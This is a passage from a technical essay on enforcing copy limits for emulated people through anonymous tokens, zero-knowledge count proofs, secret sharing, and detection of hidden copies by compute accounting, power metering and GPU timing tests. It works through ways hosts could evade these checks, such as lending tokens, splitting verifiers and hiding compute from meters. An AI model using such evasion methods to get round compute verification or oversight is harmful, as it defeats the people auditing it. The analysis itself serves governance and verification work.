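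The last row also suggests a better arrangement for Ada. Instead of one dispenser for five tokens, the registry could give her five single-token dispensers, one for each instance. The limit would still be five, and each check would take less than half the work. Her instances would not have to agree on who uses which slot, so they could not expose her by mistake. A thief who took the seed from one host could recognise only that instance's tokens. Tokens from single-token dispensers would also all look alike, whereas the proof from a larger dispenser reveals *n*, so anyone could distinguish a lineage with a limit of 5 from one with a limit of 7.

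Even a large population would not overload the registry. Checking a billion instances every hour would mean about 278,000 checks a second. If each check takes eight exponentiations, and each exponentiation takes one millisecond on a processor core, the checks would keep about 2,200 cores busy. If a serial number takes 32 bytes, an hour's list would fill 32 gigabytes. The registry could delete the list when the hour ends, because a token for 14:00 is not valid at 15:00.

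### Agreeing on the hour

Everyone has to use the same period number, and Camenisch and colleagues point out that either side could cheat by changing it. If Ada could choose the number, she could get five more tokens by claiming that the next hour had already begun. The registry could recognise one instance's token by telling that instance it was period 5,001 while everyone else was using 5,000.

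Reusing an old period number would be worse, because Ada's tokens would repeat their earlier serial numbers and the registry could calculate her identity as if she had cheated, even if she had used every token honestly. Her emulator therefore has to store the latest period number and reject any earlier one. But a host can erase that record by rewinding the emulator, so this protection needs a counter that survives a restart.

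Camenisch and colleagues advise against showing tokens close to the boundary between two periods, when clocks are most likely to differ on which period it is. An instance could instead collect its permission for the next hour during the current one. It should pick a new random minute each time, since an instance that always checks in at 17 minutes past the hour would be easy to track.

### Short-lived workers and late checks

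An instance would have to show a token before it starts, and again for every later hour. If instances had to show a token only on the hour, a host could start an extra Ada at 14:01 and delete her at 14:59 without the registry recording her. At 1,000 times human speed, she would have experienced about 40 days in that time.

This also restricts Shulman's disposable workers. If five of them start at 14:00 and finish at 14:10, they have used all of Ada's tokens for that hour, and a sixth worker has to wait until 15:00. A host could then start 120 workers a day, compared with 720 if a new one could start as soon as another finished. This limit fits the hourly rule in Ada's licence.

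But the licence also lets an instance restarted after a crash keep its slot. If Ada crashes at 14:10 and her emulator has lost its permission to run, it has to show the slot's token again, and the registry will receive a repeated serial number with a different challenge. The registry then can't distinguish an honest restart from a clone. Ada can either wait until 15:00 or rely on an extension of the scheme that tolerates a few accidental repeats.

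A shorter period would reduce the wait and shorten any overrun that the registry discovers only at the next check. But it would also give the host more tokens per day for short-lived workers.

| Period | Checks per second for a billion instances | Longest overrun before the next check, at 1,000 times human speed | Short-lived workers five slots allow per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 278,000 | 42 days | 120 |
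| 10 minutes | 1.7 million | 7 days | 720 |
| 1 minute | 16.7 million | 17 hours | 7,200 |

The registry could avoid this trade-off by giving Ada a second dispenser, used only for starts, that issues up to, say, ten tokens a day. Her emulator would have to show one of these tokens whenever it started her from a saved file. Ordinary tokens could then have a period of one minute, and a host could still start no more than ten workers a day. Restarts after crashes would count toward the same limit, so eleven genuine crashes in a day would leave one instance waiting until midnight.

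### Lent tokens and separate lists

Anonymity makes it easy to lend tokens. Suppose Ada and Boris are emulated people who are each allowed five instances. Ada runs only three and lends Boris her two spare tokens, so he can run seven. The registry receives ten valid tokens and has no reason to suspect that Boris has exceeded his limit.

Ada would probably not give Boris her dispenser, because it contains her secret key and the registry would blame her if he overused it. Boris can instead forward each challenge to one of her instances, which calculates the reply and sends it back.

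Lending tokens doesn't change the total number of licensed places, so it would put no extra strain on a safety net. But a rich lineage could rent spare tokens from thousands of others and use them to dominate an election or an army.

A host could also exploit verifiers that don't compare their lists. If Ada's three hosts reported to three separate offices, each office would accept five tokens from her, and she could run 15 instances. When the offices compared their lists, they would find the repeated serial numbers and identify her, but by then the extra instances might have been running for a day. Camenisch and colleagues require every verifier to send the tokens it accepts to a shared database.

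The registry could divide the database among 256 servers according to the first eight bits of each serial number. Two copies of the same token would always go to the same server. Serial numbers look random, so the servers would have roughly equal loads, each handling about 1,100 checks a second for a billion instances.

The guarantee that nobody gets more than *n* tokens accepted holds only if the verifiers are honest. A corrupt office could still accept a friend's token and keep it off the list. The registry could make such omissions riskier by publishing the serial numbers it accepts, so that each instance can check for its own. An instance whose token was missing could complain, but one that benefited from the omission would have no reason to.

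### Tying a token to one enclave

A host can even run two instances on one token without sending it to the registry twice. He starts two clones of Ada, gives both the registry's challenge, forwards only one reply, and shows the registry's approval to both. The registry receives one token and approves one instance, although two are running.

The online game that Camenisch and colleagues use as another example avoids this problem because a second player needs a second connection to the game server, and the server requires another token for it. The registry, however, only sends Ada a message granting permission to run, which her host can copy as easily as any other file.

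The approval therefore has to be usable in only one enclave. The 2006 scheme doesn't provide for this, but a registry could add it with standard tools:

1. Every hour, and whenever it starts, the emulator creates a fresh key pair inside the enclave. It never writes the private key to disk, so a clone started from a saved file has a different one.
2. The registry sends a random number. The emulator hashes this together with its public key and uses the result as the challenge *R*. Two clones then have different challenges even if the host gives them the same random number.
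3. The emulator sends the serial number, the identity tag, the proof and its public key, with an attestation that the key belongs to an approved emulator.
4. If the serial number is new, the registry signs a permit for that key and that hour. The emulator runs Ada only while it has a permit for its own key.

If the host forwards both replies, the registry receives the same serial number with two different challenges and can calculate Ada's identity. If he forwards only one, the other clone gets a permit for a key it doesn't have, and its emulator stops. This relies on the processor's protection against live cloning.

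The same arrangement can prevent the lending of dispensers. The emulator would use a dispenser only for the mind it is running, after checking that the dispenser's lineage number matches the one on that mind's certificate. Camenisch and colleagues say that their scheme can include these identity attributes with a few more exponentiations. Boris's emulator would then reject Ada's dispenser, and Ada's emulator would not answer for Boris.

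The attestation can undo the token's anonymity. If the chip signs with its own certificate, the registry sees the same certificate every hour and can follow that instance for as long as it stays on the machine. A *group signature*, which shows that some member of a group signed but not which one, would avoid this. Each chip could sign as one genuine chip among millions, but this would make an overloaded chip harder for the registry to spot.

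Tokens can't stop an instance that never presents one. The emulator is a public program, so someone with a readable copy of Ada's file could remove the token check and start her on an ordinary computer. No serial number would repeat, and the registry would still count five valid tokens. A game server can turn away a player without a token because nobody can play without the server, but Ada needs only hardware and electricity to run.

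The limit therefore still depends on her file staying encrypted. As a further check, banks, employers and network companies could ask for a current permit before dealing with an emulated person. This would hinder an unlicensed copy that needed to deal with the outside world, but it would not expose one that its host kept isolated.

### Two newer designs

Engineers at Apple, Google and Cloudflare have recently designed similar tokens for websites. Sites usually curb abuse by limiting the number of requests from each network address, which doesn't work well when visitors hide their addresses. Both designs below belong to Privacy Pass, a family of protocols for anonymous tokens that has its own working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

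Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, describe a credential, ARC for short, that a client obtains once and can present up to a fixed number of times in each *context*. For Ada, the context could be the name of the registry and the current hour. Each presentation includes a tag,

*tag* = (*m* + *i*)⁻¹ · *T*,

where *m* is the client's secret, *i* is a slot number that starts at 0, and *T* is a point on an elliptic curve that both sides calculate by hashing the context. Multiplying a point by a number here plays the role that exponentiation played before, so the tag is nearly the same as the 2006 serial number, with the hour moved into *T*. The client also proves that *i* is below the limit. With a limit of five, a presentation takes up 744 bytes, and a billion of them an hour would come to about 207 megabytes a second.

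ARC has no identity tag. If a sixth Ada reuses a slot, the server receives the same tag again and can refuse her, but the tag doesn't reveal who she is. If the registry checks every instance before it starts, this may suit a copy limit better than the 2006 scheme, because the sixth instance never runs and an honest restart can't expose Ada. But a host could keep trying to start extra instances without risking identification.

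ARC also has two weaknesses for this purpose. Each site has its own context and count, so three offices acting as separate sites would again allow Ada 15 instances. The cryptography draft hides the slot number, but Yun and colleagues' format for the finished token still has a field that sends it openly. If the registry could see slot 4, that would reveal that the token's owner had a limit of at least five.

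The other design works like a prepaid card. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes a credential (ACT) that contains a credit balance and a random number called a *nullifier*. To spend a credit, the client reveals the nullifier and proves that the balance is large enough, without revealing the balance. The issuer checks that nobody has used the nullifier before, then returns a new credential with the remaining credits and a new nullifier that the issuer can't see.

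Schlesinger and Meunier (2026) call the new credential a refund in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*. The client can't spend anything else until the refund arrives, so each credential supports only one live session. If Ada had five credentials with 24 credits each, her five instances could each spend one credit an hour and collect new credentials every day.

| | 2006 scheme | ARC | ACT |
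| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If someone uses a token twice | The registry learns whose it is | The registry refuses it | The registry refuses it |
| Instances per credential | Up to *n* at once | Up to the limit at once | One at a time |
| Revocation | The registry publishes an update that the revoked dispenser can't use | The registry waits for the credential to expire | The registry withholds the refund |
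| What the client has to store | Key, seed, signature, current period and next slot | Credential and next slot in each context | Latest credential, or the secrets for a refund still due |
| Who can check a token | Anyone with the registry's public key | Only the issuer | Only the issuer |

ACT allows the quickest revocation, but the registry can't use it against a chosen person. The registry can refuse a refund to a session that requests one, but it can't tell whether that session is Ada's. To end her licence, it would have to wait until she came back for new credentials under her own name.

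Schlesinger and Meunier note that if someone copies a credential, only the first copy to reach the server can be spent. If a thief's Ada gets there first, she receives the refund and keeps running, while the registry refuses the original. The count stays at five, but it may include the thief's Ada instead of the original.

A lost refund is also a problem, because the old credential becomes invalid as soon as the client spends it, and Ada has nothing to show until the registry resends the refund. The draft allows servers to keep refunds for late requests, but also to delete them after a time limit. If the server has deleted the refund, a website visitor has to ask for a new credential, but Ada could have one of her instances stopped by a network fault.

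The last row of the table matters most if the registry is corrupt. In ARC and ACT, checking a token requires the issuer's private key, so the issuer and the verifier have to be the same organisation. A host or watchdog therefore has to trust the registry's checks. In the 2006 scheme, an independent body could verify every token and keep its own list of serial numbers, which would make it much harder for the registry to ignore extra instances run by a friend.

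### Old tokens and future computers

ARC is no longer on track to become a standard. IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* records that the Privacy Pass group adopted it on 22 October 2025, on condition that a panel of cryptographers approved it before the group's final review. The group stopped work on 22 July 2026. According to the history page of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, it had been unable to develop an "attractive version of ARC with post-quantum unlinkability", one in which even a quantum computer could not link a person's tokens. Both drafts expired on 3 September, and the status page of *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* now lists it as a "Dead WG Document".

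This property matters because a large quantum computer could work backwards from *tag* and *T* to *m* + *i*. For one client, that sum is always one of the same five values, every hour. A registry that had kept its old tags could therefore sort them by person years later.

The 2006 scheme would reveal even more. From a single serial number, the same computer could recover the seed, then calculate the mask and read Ada's public key from the identity tag. This would identify by name everyone who had ever shown a token, including people who never broke the limit. Deleting the lists every hour would prevent this, but Ada can't check that the registry deletes them, and an emulated person might live long enough for someone to build such a computer.

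ACT should hold up better. Schlesinger and Katz say its unlinkability is "information-theoretic", meaning no amount of computing power can break it. The nullifiers are random numbers, so there is no formula to reverse. A quantum computer could still calculate the issuer's private key from its public key and forge credits. That would ruin the count from then on, but it would not expose anyone's past. The registry could switch to a different scheme before that happened.

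ACT is not a standard either. Its two authors submitted the specification as individuals in February 2026, and the draft was due to expire in August unless they renewed it. Schlesinger says in a set of slides, also titled *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, that Cloudflare and Google were exploring its use to limit the request rates of AI agents. This is probably the closest anyone has come to using such tokens on software that acts for itself, but it would limit how often an agent can use a service, and an operator could still run any number of copies of the agent.

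## Proving the total with zero-knowledge proofs

If a registry checks Ada's tokens itself, it collects the serial number of every running instance, and outsiders may have to trust its count. With zero-knowledge proofs, the hosts could keep the lists of serial numbers themselves and prove to anyone who asked that no lineage exceeds its limit.

### How a proof convinces without revealing anything

The *prover* makes a proof, and the *verifier* checks it. Suppose a host wants to prove to the registry that it knows a secret key, 9, without revealing the key. The matching public key is 6, because 2⁹ = 512 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 23. Anyone could find the 9 by trial and error with numbers this small, but finding the secret key is infeasible when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

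1. The host picks a random number, say 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
2. The registry replies with a random challenge, say 2.
3. The host calculates 3 + 2 × 9 = 21 and sends 10, the remainder after division by 11. It can do this because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.
4. The registry checks that 2¹⁰ and 8 × 6² leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 12.

*Completeness* means that if the claim is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts. Here it follows from the rules for powers, since 2³ × (2⁹)² = 2²¹.

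*Soundness* means that a prover making a false claim has only a negligible chance of succeeding. If a host could answer two different challenges after sending the same 8, it could calculate the key from its own answers, by the same subtraction that exposes a token used twice. A host without the key can therefore prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges, and real systems have far more. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system for proving that a language model produced a given text, and reports a soundness error of 1 in 2¹⁰³.

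*Zero knowledge* means the verifier could have produced everything it receives without the prover's help. Anyone can choose the challenge 2 and the reply 10 first, then calculate the 8 that makes the check work. A record of the exchange looks the same whether or not someone knew the key, so it can't contain information about the key. The exchange convinces the registry only because the host had to send the 8 before it saw the challenge. To let other people check a proof later, provers usually compute the challenge by hashing everything sent so far, so they can't choose it in advance.

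Solberg's proof is sound but not zero-knowledge, and Solberg warns that about 20,000 proofs of this kind would leak a secret model. A host that sent one every minute would reach that number in about two weeks, though Ada's much larger file would probably take longer to leak.

Hosts could use zero-knowledge proofs for two different claims. A *computation proof* would show that every step of Ada's emulation followed correctly from the step before. A *count proof* would show that a log of tokens contains no more instances of each lineage than the law permits. The computation proof doesn't limit copies, although it looks like the stronger guarantee because it covers everything that happens to Ada. It also takes an enormous amount of computation.

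### Proving every step of a mind

To make a computation proof, the prover first writes the whole calculation as equations, including every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main methods for neural networks. One is the *lookup*, which covers rules that are awkward to write as arithmetic, such as a neuron firing at a threshold. The prover lists every valid pair of input and output in a table and shows that each pair it used is there.

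*Sumcheck* is a way to check long additions, such as the total input to a neuron. Suppose a host claims that the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 10. The formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + *y* gives these four numbers when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

1. The host adds the formula's values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, which gives 3 + 4*x*, and sends that. The registry checks that its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 10, as they do (3 + 7).
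2. The registry picks a random *x*, say 5, where 3 + 4*x* is 23. The host sends *f*(5, *y*) = 11 + *y*, and the registry checks that 11 + 12 = 23.
3. The registry picks a random *y*, say 9, where 11 + *y* is 20. It then checks a single value of the original formula, *f*(5, 9) = 1 + 10 + 9 = 20.

A host that claimed 11 would have to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random *x* would almost certainly expose it. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes *n* rounds, so 47 rounds would be enough for 100 trillion synapses. The verifier's work stays small, but the prover still has to go through every term.

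### The price of a computation proof

The computing needed for a proof depends first on how much calculation an emulation needs. The usual estimates come from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They give 10¹⁸ operations a second for a network of simple spiking neurons, but the factors in their table (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 time steps a second) multiply to 10¹⁹. Using 10¹⁴ connections instead would give the printed figure.

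Modelling each neuron's electrical behaviour in detail raises the estimate to 10²², and adding the cell's chemistry raises it to 10²⁵. According to AI Impacts (2015), participants in the roadmap's workshop considered these three levels of detail the most plausible. Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses a much lower figure of 10¹⁵ for matching a brain's abilities rather than reproducing one person's brain.

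The other factor is how much longer it takes to prove a computation than to run it. The table multiplies recent measurements for AI models by 10¹⁸. The last column assumes the proof is made on the same machines that could run Ada at human speed.

| System | What it proves | Slowdown | Equivalent operations per second of Ada's life | Time to prove one hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sable | A text from a 32-billion-parameter model, without zero knowledge | 41–50 | 4.1–5 × 10¹⁹ | About 2 days |
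| FlashProve | The next word from a 400-billion-parameter model | 71–93 | 7.1–9.3 × 10¹⁹ | 3–4 days |
| zkLLM | One layer of a 7-billion-parameter model | 249–341 | 2.5–3.4 × 10²⁰ | 10–14 days |
| VeriLoRA | One step of further training for a 7-billion-parameter model | 5,000–11,100 | 5 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²² | 7–15 months |

Solberg measured the first slowdown. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives the slowdown for FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, and Xia and colleagues measured the other two. These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because each team compared its prover with a different way of running the model.

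Proving has become much faster. zkLLM, published in 2024, took almost 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, and Solberg reports a proving time 40 to 64 times shorter per parameter and word fragment. Checking is already quick. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) verifies the output of small language models in 1 to 3.7 seconds.

If 550 GPUs could run Ada at human speed, generating proofs as fast as she runs would take another 22,550 to 27,500 GPUs at Sable's slowdown, and up to 6.1 million at VeriLoRA's. A more detailed emulation would multiply these numbers by 10,000 or more. These estimates for emulated minds are inferred from measurements of AI models, and there are several reasons to think the true numbers would be higher.

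Most provers for language models benefit from the model staying the same. Xia and colleagues found that proofs about VeriLoRA's fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the input was 64 or 2,048 word fragments long. Ada's synapses change as she learns, so her prover would have to commit to them again each time they change. Even VeriLoRA trains only a small addition to a fixed model.

There would also be far more data. Recording the state of 86 billion neurons 1,000 times a second, at four bytes each, would produce 344 terabytes for every second of Ada's life. If every synapse could change at each step, the total would be 400 petabytes. A prover can avoid storing all this data by recalculating it, as Sable does, but recalculating takes time.

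Ada might have to change as well. Ordinary AI software uses rounded decimals, and its results can depend on the order in which a chip adds them up, so Solberg proves an exact whole-number version of the model. The most likely next word fragment is the same in both versions in only 86.3% of cases. The whole-number version's scores on two standard tests stay within about two percentage points of the original's, so the differences may not matter much for a language model, but nobody knows whether a whole-number version of Ada would still be the same mind.

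Faster hardware will help, but perhaps less than its makers' figures suggest. Xia and colleagues cite a design that made sumcheck nearly eight times faster but the complete proof at most 1.64 times faster, because other steps became the bottleneck.

### Cheaper checks, and why they still don't count copies

A verifier could check random samples instead of the whole run. Suppose a host commits to Ada's state every second and has to prove 36 randomly chosen seconds in each hour. If proving a second costs 50 times as much as running her for that second, this adds 50% to the cost of running her. If the host has tampered with 1% of the seconds, the verifier has a 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30%, chance of catching it in an hour and a 99.98% chance in a day.

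Song's system samples in a similar way, but by default it can accept a response in which just under half the computation is wrong. This may be enough to catch a company that substitutes a cheaper model, but Ada would want a much stricter threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving take 6.6 times as much work.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to an entire run of a model in 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof takes 388 seconds. However, the verifier receives the actual activity of the sampled neurons and the weights between them, which in Ada's case would be a sample of her mind.

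Even a full zero-knowledge proof hides Ada only from the verifier. The machine that makes the proof needs every value in the calculation, so it has to read her whole mind. That machine would have to be another enclave, with the same weaknesses.

A computation proof could still help Ada by showing that her host had not edited her thoughts. The proof would have to refer to her registered scan, because it shows only that the provider ran the model it committed to. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps a model's size but chooses weights that make most of the calculation trivial, and the proof is still valid.

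But this kind of proof does not help with counting. Song writes that such a proof is about having a valid record of the computation, "not about which GPU executed what". A host could give valid proofs for five instances and run a sixth without giving one. As with the public ledger, two Adas that received identical inputs could share one proof.

### Building a count proof

A count proof uses only a list of instances, not Ada's thoughts. Each hour, every host logs one entry for each instance it runs, containing the serial number from the instance's token and the instance's lineage number. The host hashes each entry together with a long random string, as in an ordinary commitment. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one hash is left, the *root*. This structure is a *hash tree*, or Merkle tree. Publishing the root commits the host to the whole log, because changing any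 entry would change the root.

To show that the third of four entries is in the log, the host reveals that entry and its random string, along with the hash of the fourth entry and the joint hash of the first two. The verifier can calculate the root from these. Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below it, so a log of about a billion entries has 30 levels (2³⁰ is 1.07 billion), and a membership proof needs 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up less than a kilobyte. Doubling the population would add one hash to the proof.

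An ordinary membership proof reveals which entry it is about. The method in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) can prove hash function and hash tree operations in zero knowledge, so a host could also prove facts about its entries without revealing them.

Proving the total takes little computation compared with proving a mind. Solberg's prover takes 2.8 microseconds for each hash, or 84 microseconds for the 30 in a membership proof. Proving a complete tree of a billion entries involves about two billion hashes, which would take 100 minutes on one GPU, so two GPUs could keep up with an hourly check of the whole population. The real time would be longer, because this estimate leaves out part of the proof and all the work of making it zero-knowledge. But even a hundred times as much computation would need only 200 GPUs, which is fewer than Ada needs just to run.

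**Proving that the serial numbers are distinct.** Suppose the combined log contains the serial numbers 41, 17 and 88. The prover commits to a sorted list, 17, 41, 88, and proves that each number is larger than the one before, which would be impossible if any number appeared twice. It must also prove that the sorted list contains the same numbers as the log. For this it takes a random number, say 100, from a hash of both commitments and compares two products:

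(100 − 41)(100 − 17)(100 − 88) = 58,764

(100 − 17)(100 − 41)(100 − 88) = 58,764.

If the prover had changed 41 to 42 in the sorted list, the second product would be 57,768. Two different lists of *n* numbers give equal products for fewer than *n* choices of the random number. With a billion entries and 2¹²⁴ choices, the size of Sable's range, a false list would pass with probability about 1 in 2⁹⁴.

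Someone has to see all the serial numbers to sort them. The hosts could send the serial numbers, without the lineage numbers, to a shared prover, but that prover would then have the list that the registry no longer collects. The prover would have to run in an enclave or delete the list every hour.

If every entry has a valid token, checking that the serial numbers are distinct is enough to enforce Ada's limit, because her dispensers can produce only five serial numbers an hour. Proving the total separately adds a second check and can enforce limits that tokens don't cover.

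The hosts need commitments they can add up. With small numbers again, a host with *n* instances picks a random number *r* and publishes the remainder when 2ⁿ × 3ʳ is divided by 23.

| Host | Instances of Ada (*n*) | Random number (*r*) | Published commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 8 |

The second and third hosts publish the same number although their counts differ, so no one can work out a host's count from that number alone. The registry multiplies the three commitments and gets 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so 13 is a commitment to the total, with *n* = 5 and *r* = 14.

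One of Ada's instances can now collect the three counts and random numbers and prove that 5 minus the total is not negative. It commits to this difference as three binary digits and proves that each digit is 0 or 1. A total of 5 leaves 0, which three binary digits can represent. A total of 6 would leave −1, which becomes a number far too large for three binary digits when a real system takes remainders. The registry doesn't have to trust the instance that makes the proof, because a false proof would fail.

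Each host also has to prove that its own count matches its log and isn't negative. Otherwise two hosts could run four instances each while the third committed to −3, and the total would still be 5.

The registry then learns that Ada is within her limit, but not that the total is five or that the hosts have two, two and one copies. If only these three hosts make commitments for Ada, the registry still learns which hosts she uses. To hide that, every host would have to commit to a count for every lineage, and nearly all of those counts would be zero.

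The same method could limit subjective hours without revealing how fast anyone runs. Suppose Ada's first host runs two instances at 1,000 times human speed, the second runs one at 200 times and one at 50 times, and the third runs one at normal speed. In an hour, the hosts produce 2,000, 250 and 1 subjective hours. They could commit to these numbers and prove that the sum is below a legal cap of 5,000. The registry would still rely on the emulators to report their speeds accurately.

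### Adding the counts on separate servers

Secret sharing, which World uses to compare irises, is a simpler way to add up Ada's instances. Each host splits its count into three random-looking shares, modulo 100, and sends them to servers run by three independent bodies.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Hidden count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First host | 31 | 90 | 81 | 2 |
| Second host | 14 | 55 | 33 | 2 |
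| Third host | 72 | 8 | 21 | 1 |
| Sum, modulo 100 | 17 | 53 | 35 | 5 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the sum. The sums total 105, which reduces to 5. No server learns any host's count, and because the work is ordinary addition, counting even a billion instances would take very little computing power.

The servers can't check the counts that go into the sum. The third host could send shares of 97, which is equivalent to −3 modulo 100, and so remove three extra instances from the total. The servers could require a short zero-knowledge proof that each count is between 0 and 5. This would rule out negative counts, but a host running two instances could still report one.

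Privacy depends on the servers not colluding, since all three together could reconstruct every count. A count proof doesn't need that assumption, and it reveals only that the total is within the limit, while the servers reveal the exact total. The servers could hide the total by jointly comparing it with 5, much as World's computers compare iris distances with a threshold, but this takes more communication.

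Secret-shared totals would probably be enough for a government that wants statistics on how many emulated people are running, but they are a poor way to enforce a licence against a host that profits from cheating.

### What connects the log to the machines

A count proof covers only what is in the log. If a host runs six copies of Ada but logs five, the proof still passes because every statement in it is true, and better cryptography would not change that.

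Protected hardware can make the log harder to falsify. The approved emulator, not the host's staff, would write an entry whenever it started Ada. It would then stop her unless it received a membership proof for that entry under that hour's public root. Checking 30 hashes takes microseconds, so the check would hardly slow her down. Everyone would have to see the same root, because a host could otherwise show each instance a different log.

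This arrangement relies on attestation, so a host that can forge an attestation could run an emulator that skips the log. Proposals for verifying how companies train AI models also rely on hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang suggest using zero-knowledge proofs for this verification, but according to Xia and colleagues, the design also has to observe the traffic between machines, through either a physical tap or a network card that can attest to the software it runs.

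Inspectors could check the log against the machines without reading anyone's mind. If a host's building uses much more power than its logged instances should need, they would have a reason to look further. But they can inspect only the buildings they know about, and a host could run the sixth Ada somewhere else.

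## Looking for copies that were never registered

Every method so far works only if an instance contacts the registry or appears in a host's log. The registry could correctly list five instances of Ada while a hundred more ran elsewhere. To find the others, someone has to examine computers instead of reports.

The encryption that protects Ada also makes unregistered copies of her harder to find. From outside, an enclave draws power and exchanges unreadable data whether it is running a person or a weather forecast, so a host could run a sixth copy of Ada and report it as a forecast. Bostrom and Shulman expect that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide in a digital society.

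*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates three tasks: checking the declared uses of computers, checking that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and checking that nobody has a secret data centre. Tokens and count proofs help only with declared instances.

### How much computing a host must account for

Suppose one of Ada's hosts has a site with 10,000 accelerators, meaning GPUs or similar chips. Suppose also that better software has cut the needs of an emulated person from the 550 GPUs estimated earlier to 20. If the host can account for 8,000 accelerators, the other 2,000 could run 100 hidden instances. In general, if a site has *N* accelerators, the host can account for a share *a* of them, and an emulation needs *m*, the number of hidden instances is at most

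(1 − *a*) × *N*/*m*.

To cap hidden instances at five, the host may leave only 100 accelerators unexplained, so it has to account for 99% of the site.

| Share accounted for | Accelerators left over | Possible hidden instances at 20 each | At 550 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 2,000 | 100 | 3 |
| 95% | 500 | 25 | 0 |
| 99% | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0 | 0 |

More efficient emulation therefore makes a copy limit harder to enforce. The figures assume human speed, and a slower Ada might fit on fewer chips. They also cover only one site. If a thousand such sites each reached 99%, they could still hide a total of 5,000 instances, all of which could be Ada.

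*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this approach compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, a verifier checks it, and the operator then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart had large AI training runs in mind, and Baker and colleagues also focus on uses of thousands of chips for months, but a violation of Ada's limit could take 20 chips for an hour.

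The verifier could check the register by re-running a random sample of the logged jobs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes how to predict a language model's exact output across several generations of NVIDIA chips, so a host can't blame a mismatch on rounding errors. If 1% of the logged jobs were fake, re-running 300 of them would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. The verifier would also have to check what each program is, because a mind logged as a forecast could still produce a matching re-run.

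This can't work for Ada's own instances. Re-running an hour of her life would create another Ada who lives through that hour. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. The check would break the rule it was meant to enforce, and whoever ran it would need access to her mind.

### What an electricity meter can show

An electricity meter exposes much less than a re-run. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a host could do without a perfect meter detecting it. On an NVIDIA A100, one operation in a common 16-bit number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules of energy, depending mostly on the numbers involved. A hidden operation could use as little as 0.51 picojoules.

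A host can exploit this range by doing its declared work cheaply and passing off the energy it saves as part of a more expensive run. Each declared operation then gives cover for (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51, or about 2.14, hidden ones. Hidden work also needs time on the machine. If declared work takes up a share *u* of the machine's capacity, the hidden work, measured against the same capacity, can't exceed the smaller of

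2.14*u* + 0.26 and 2(1 − *u*).

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the power an idle machine draws. The 2 reflects an 8-bit format that runs twice as fast. The two limits meet at *u* = 0.42, where both equal 1.16, so a meter alone can't rule out hidden work exceeding what the whole machine could do in the declared format.

For the site with 10,000 accelerators, 1.16 would mean up to 580 hidden instances. This is an upper bound, because a host may not be able to reach all the favourable conditions at once. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41, or 205 instances. With the tightest restrictions they considered, the bound fell to 0.059, or 29 instances, still almost six times the 0.01 that the example requires. They measured single A100 chips, and nobody knows whether an emulation could use arithmetic that uses so few resources. Some of their restrictions also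 require re-running the declared work, so they can't be used on registered minds.

### Licences, challenges and erased memory

A government could require a licence for every large computing job. The licensing office would then learn who runs what, when and for whom, including much that has nothing to do with emulated people. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralise information and power, and they limit their proposals to very large users partly for that reason. A copy limit that has to cover operations as small as 20 accelerators would affect far more people.

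Applicants can also lie. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer who claims that 80% of a data centre serves users when the whole facility is training one model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests recognising large training runs by outward signs, such as steady peak use and the pattern of communication between chips. An emulation might also have a recognisable pattern, but no emulation exists yet to learn it from, and a host could disguise the pattern with dummy traffic.

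Since hidden work needs spare capacity, a verifier could try to use that capacity up. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) send a GPU puzzles and time the answers. Some puzzles need many guesses in parallel, while others need a long chain of steps that can't run in parallel. Another test measures access speed to tell whether data is in the GPU's own memory. A late answer suggests that the GPU was busy with something else. The method works without trusted chips and reveals little to the verifier beyond speed, but Monfared and colleagues present the results as heuristic indicators, not proof.

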